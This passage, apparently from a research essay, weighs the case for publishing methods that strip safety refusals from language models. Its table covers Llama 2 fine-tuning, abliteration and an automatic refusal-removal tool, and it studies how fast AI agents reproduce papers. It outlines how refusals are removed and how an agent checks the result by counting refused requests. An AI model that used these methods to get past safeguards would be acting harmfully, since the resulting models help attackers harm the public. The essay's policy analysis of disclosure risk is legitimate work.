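The sum leaves out the benefits of publishing. A paper also gives defenders the method earlier, so a full calculation would need a second pair of curves for them. The sum also counts every month of use as equally harmful, although using the method to plan an attack is far more harmful than using it to write rude fiction.

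Researchers have measured part of this gap for software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws where disclosure was limited. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. The effect was greater when many flaws were being reported at once, perhaps because attackers choose times when defenders are busy.

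The total volume of attacks didn't change, however. Full disclosure mainly moved attacks earlier in the life of a flaw, which still matters because fewer users have installed a fix by then. The unchanged total also suggests that attackers may switch between methods depending on what is available. If so, counting the people who use one method will overstate how much extra harm it causes.

### Time to a public equivalent

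The cases described so far differ in how much the team disclosed, how much skill an imitator needed and how soon something equivalent was available.

| Case | Level of disclosure | Skill needed to use it | Time to a public equivalent | Could anyone fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | General idea, cost and results | Fine-tuning, plus making a dataset | None, since Yang's recipe was already public | Not in copies of Llama 2 |
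| Qi and colleagues' obedience conversations, 2023 | Complete training set and code | Uploading examples to a paid service | Unknown | Yes, for the hosted model |
| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | Code | Programming | Unknown for abliteration, none for refusal removal in general | Only in later models |
| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | Most of the design, without the prompt | Programming | At most 17 months, by when commercial coding agents could do such work | Yes, OpenAI could restrict the model |
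| FAR.AI's toolkit, 2025 | Code and data | Research experience and a powerful machine | None, since both methods were public | Only in later models |
| OpenAI's training of gpt-oss, 2025 | General outline | A skilled team, a large budget and expert data | No equivalent known | Only before release |
| The automatic removal tool, 2025 | Code | Running one command | None for specialists, unknown for beginners | Only in later models |
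| Young's versions of OLMo-2-32B, 2026 | Altered models | Running a model | No public version found, but easy to make with public software | Not in copies of OLMo-2 |

Most of the methods that are quickly rediscovered are ways to remove a model's refusals. For these, there is a good argument that publication gives attackers little they wouldn't soon find themselves, but it applies only to attackers who can fine-tune a model.

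Measuring the time to an equivalent works less well for the automatic tool, because a specialist would call the older abliteration scripts equivalent and a beginner wouldn't. A single figure can be misleading unless it comes with a description of the user.

The 17 months for Fang's agent is an upper limit, because it is counted to the September 2025 attacks with Anthropic's coding agent, and suitable products were on sale before then. The figure also covers only the agent as a whole. Nobody can say when someone else wrote an equally good prompt, because Fang's team never released the original.

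### Methods that nobody finds again

The table makes rediscovery look quick partly because slow cases are hard to see. Suppose evaluators withhold ten methods. Other people publish equivalents of four within three months, and nobody finds the other six for five years. Someone searching the literature would see the four matches and conclude that rediscovery takes three months, even though most of the methods stayed secret for at least five years.

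Once Arditi's team had published abliteration, no one else had a reason to invent it, so we can't know how long others would have taken to discover it. The parallel papers on Llama 2 are informative because the teams worked at the same time. But several teams are more likely to have the same idea at once if it is obvious, so these papers are weak evidence about methods that required unusual insight.

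People who rediscover a method and keep quiet, like the LessWrong commenter, bias the evidence in the other direction by making rediscovery look rarer than it is. Developers may know many elicitation tricks that they treat as trade secrets, and criminals may also know many that they keep to themselves. Withholding a method protects less than it seems to if attackers have silently rediscovered it, though silent rediscovery by other researchers doesn't help attackers.

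Security researchers can partly avoid these problems because a browser's maker receives private reports from many people and can count the duplicates. Evaluators have no common place to report elicitation methods. They could create one by giving a trusted organization a dated description of each method they withhold, and the organization could later check whether anyone had published an equivalent. After a few years, this would give a fairer estimate of how often methods are rediscovered, because it would include those that nobody else had found. The collection would be a tempting target for thieves, so the descriptions would have to be brief or well guarded.

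Until someone does this, the argument that others will soon find a method is a guess unless another team has already published something close to it.

### When each paper adds only a little

Suppose two teams have the same method, and nobody else would find it for two years. Each team expects the other to publish within a month. Using the invented numbers from before, each can truthfully say its own paper would add only 100 attacker-months before any packaging, because attackers would otherwise wait just one month. But if both teams kept quiet, attackers would wait two years, so the two papers together add 2,400 attacker-months.

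*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* rejects the excuse that others will publish soon anyway. It considers what rule a whole field should follow. Under a shared rule, a team can't justify publishing by pointing to the papers it expects from colleagues.

A shared rule on withholding a method helps only if most people who have the method follow it. So many people had already found refusal removal, some by accident, that such a rule would have caused little delay even if every evaluator had stayed silent. A method like OpenAI's biology training is much better suited to a shared rule because only a few organisations could develop it. They could realistically agree on what to withhold, and each would know who else had to keep the agreement.

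Disclosures can also add up when they cover different parts of a method. For example, a reader could combine Yang's recipe with Lermen's evidence that refusal removal worked on the largest Llama 2. Wallace and colleagues worried about a similar build-up across model releases, each only slightly more capable than the last. A team that compares its paper only with what is already public will nearly always find that the paper adds little, however much the public total has grown.

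Combining scattered details used to take a patient expert. *ReproAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns a research paper into working software. The system records what the paper requires and searches related public code for evidence of details the paper omits. So a setting that one team withholds may be recoverable from code another team released for a different purpose.

### AI agents and the missing details

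*PaperBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, the best agent in early 2025 scored 27% on a set of papers where people scored 41%. Agents improved quickly on an easier kind of test, in which they run code that the original researchers released. The best score on the hardest tasks in one such benchmark, CORE-Bench, rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, and its maintainers declared it solved.

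Agents still do much worse without the code. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from a leading machine learning conference, along with whatever their authors had released. The agents had to reproduce one central result from each paper with their own experiment.

| What the papers' authors had released | Share of papers the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|
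| Code, data and model weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code, though the data was public | 15% |

These categories roughly match levels of disclosure for an elicitation method, and the drop from 41% to 15% suggests that withholding code still gives some protection. But the groups contained different papers, which may explain some of the drop. People also struggle to reproduce papers without code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (about 64%) without using the original researchers' code.

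The 15% figure is probably too low for an attacker using the best models. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and it ran each agent only once per paper. A confirmed reproduction cost $66 on average, counting failed attempts, so an attacker could afford to try many times. The most common mistake, which accounted for 63 of the 400 runs, was to write out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

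That mistake would be easy to avoid when removing refusals. An agent can send the altered model a list of requests, count the refusals and try again if there are too many. Checking whether a model has become better at planning biological work is much harder, because someone has to know the right answers. Agents should therefore help more with copying refusal removal than with copying OpenAI's biology training.

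Stronger agents are also better at guessing what a paper leaves out. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, but not the code or results. The best agent got the direction of an effect right for 91% of the estimates it produced, compared with 68% for guessing "positive" every time. Over 80% of its estimates also fell within the original study's margin of error.

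Gaps in the papers caused the largest share of the errors. Two papers, for example, didn't specify which codes in the data stood for Democrats. Some agents guessed wrong, but a better one guessed right and came closer to the published result. The exact shares are uncertain because an AI model labeled the causes, and people who checked a sample agreed with only two-thirds of its labels. But the examples show that leaving out a detail gives little protection when an agent can try the likely values.

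Kohler and colleagues supplied the original data, whereas Lermen's team, Volkov and OpenAI all withheld theirs. An agent can often work out a missing setting, but it can't reconstruct an expert dataset from a description. Withholding data matters little for refusal removal, but it should remain an obstacle for longer in specialist biology training.

Developers can train agents to get better at this kind of guessing. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters to recreate figures they had removed from papers. The model could delegate the programming to GPT-5.5. It beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each working alone, on 73% of tasks from machine learning papers and 60% of tasks from papers that applied AI to other sciences, which it hadn't trained on. The average gains were only 6% to 8%,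 but they came from training a fairly small model to direct the work better.

Agents are worse at reproducing papers' results outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers 93 tasks, mostly in fields such as electronics, chemistry and materials science, where agents have to run specialist simulation software. The best agent, using GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the available credit on average but fully reproduced only 14% of the results. On 71 of the tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. But an attacker doesn't need to match a published figure, and a method that works most of the time may be enough.

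Agents did poorly when researchers withheld the whole method. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a research question and the scope of the experiment, and asked them to rediscover a known finding. The best agent scored below 50 on a 100-point scale that combines accuracy and completeness. Most failures came from planning the research or drawing conclusions, not from writing the code. The agents used models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best, so the score is a poor guide to what agents can rediscover today. The pattern of failures does suggest that the general idea of a method can help an imitator more than the code, although teams usually publish the idea and withhold the code.

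These tests used mostly harmless research. A hosted agent might refuse to rebuild an attack, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent in *RECLAIM* overall, has open weights, so an attacker can remove its refusals.

Better agents speed up rediscovery, so a paper adds less for skilled attackers. But they also make a written description more useful to people who can't program. If an agent can turn a paper into working software on request, those people no longer have to wait for someone to package the method, and publishing only the text may help them nearly as much as releasing a tool.
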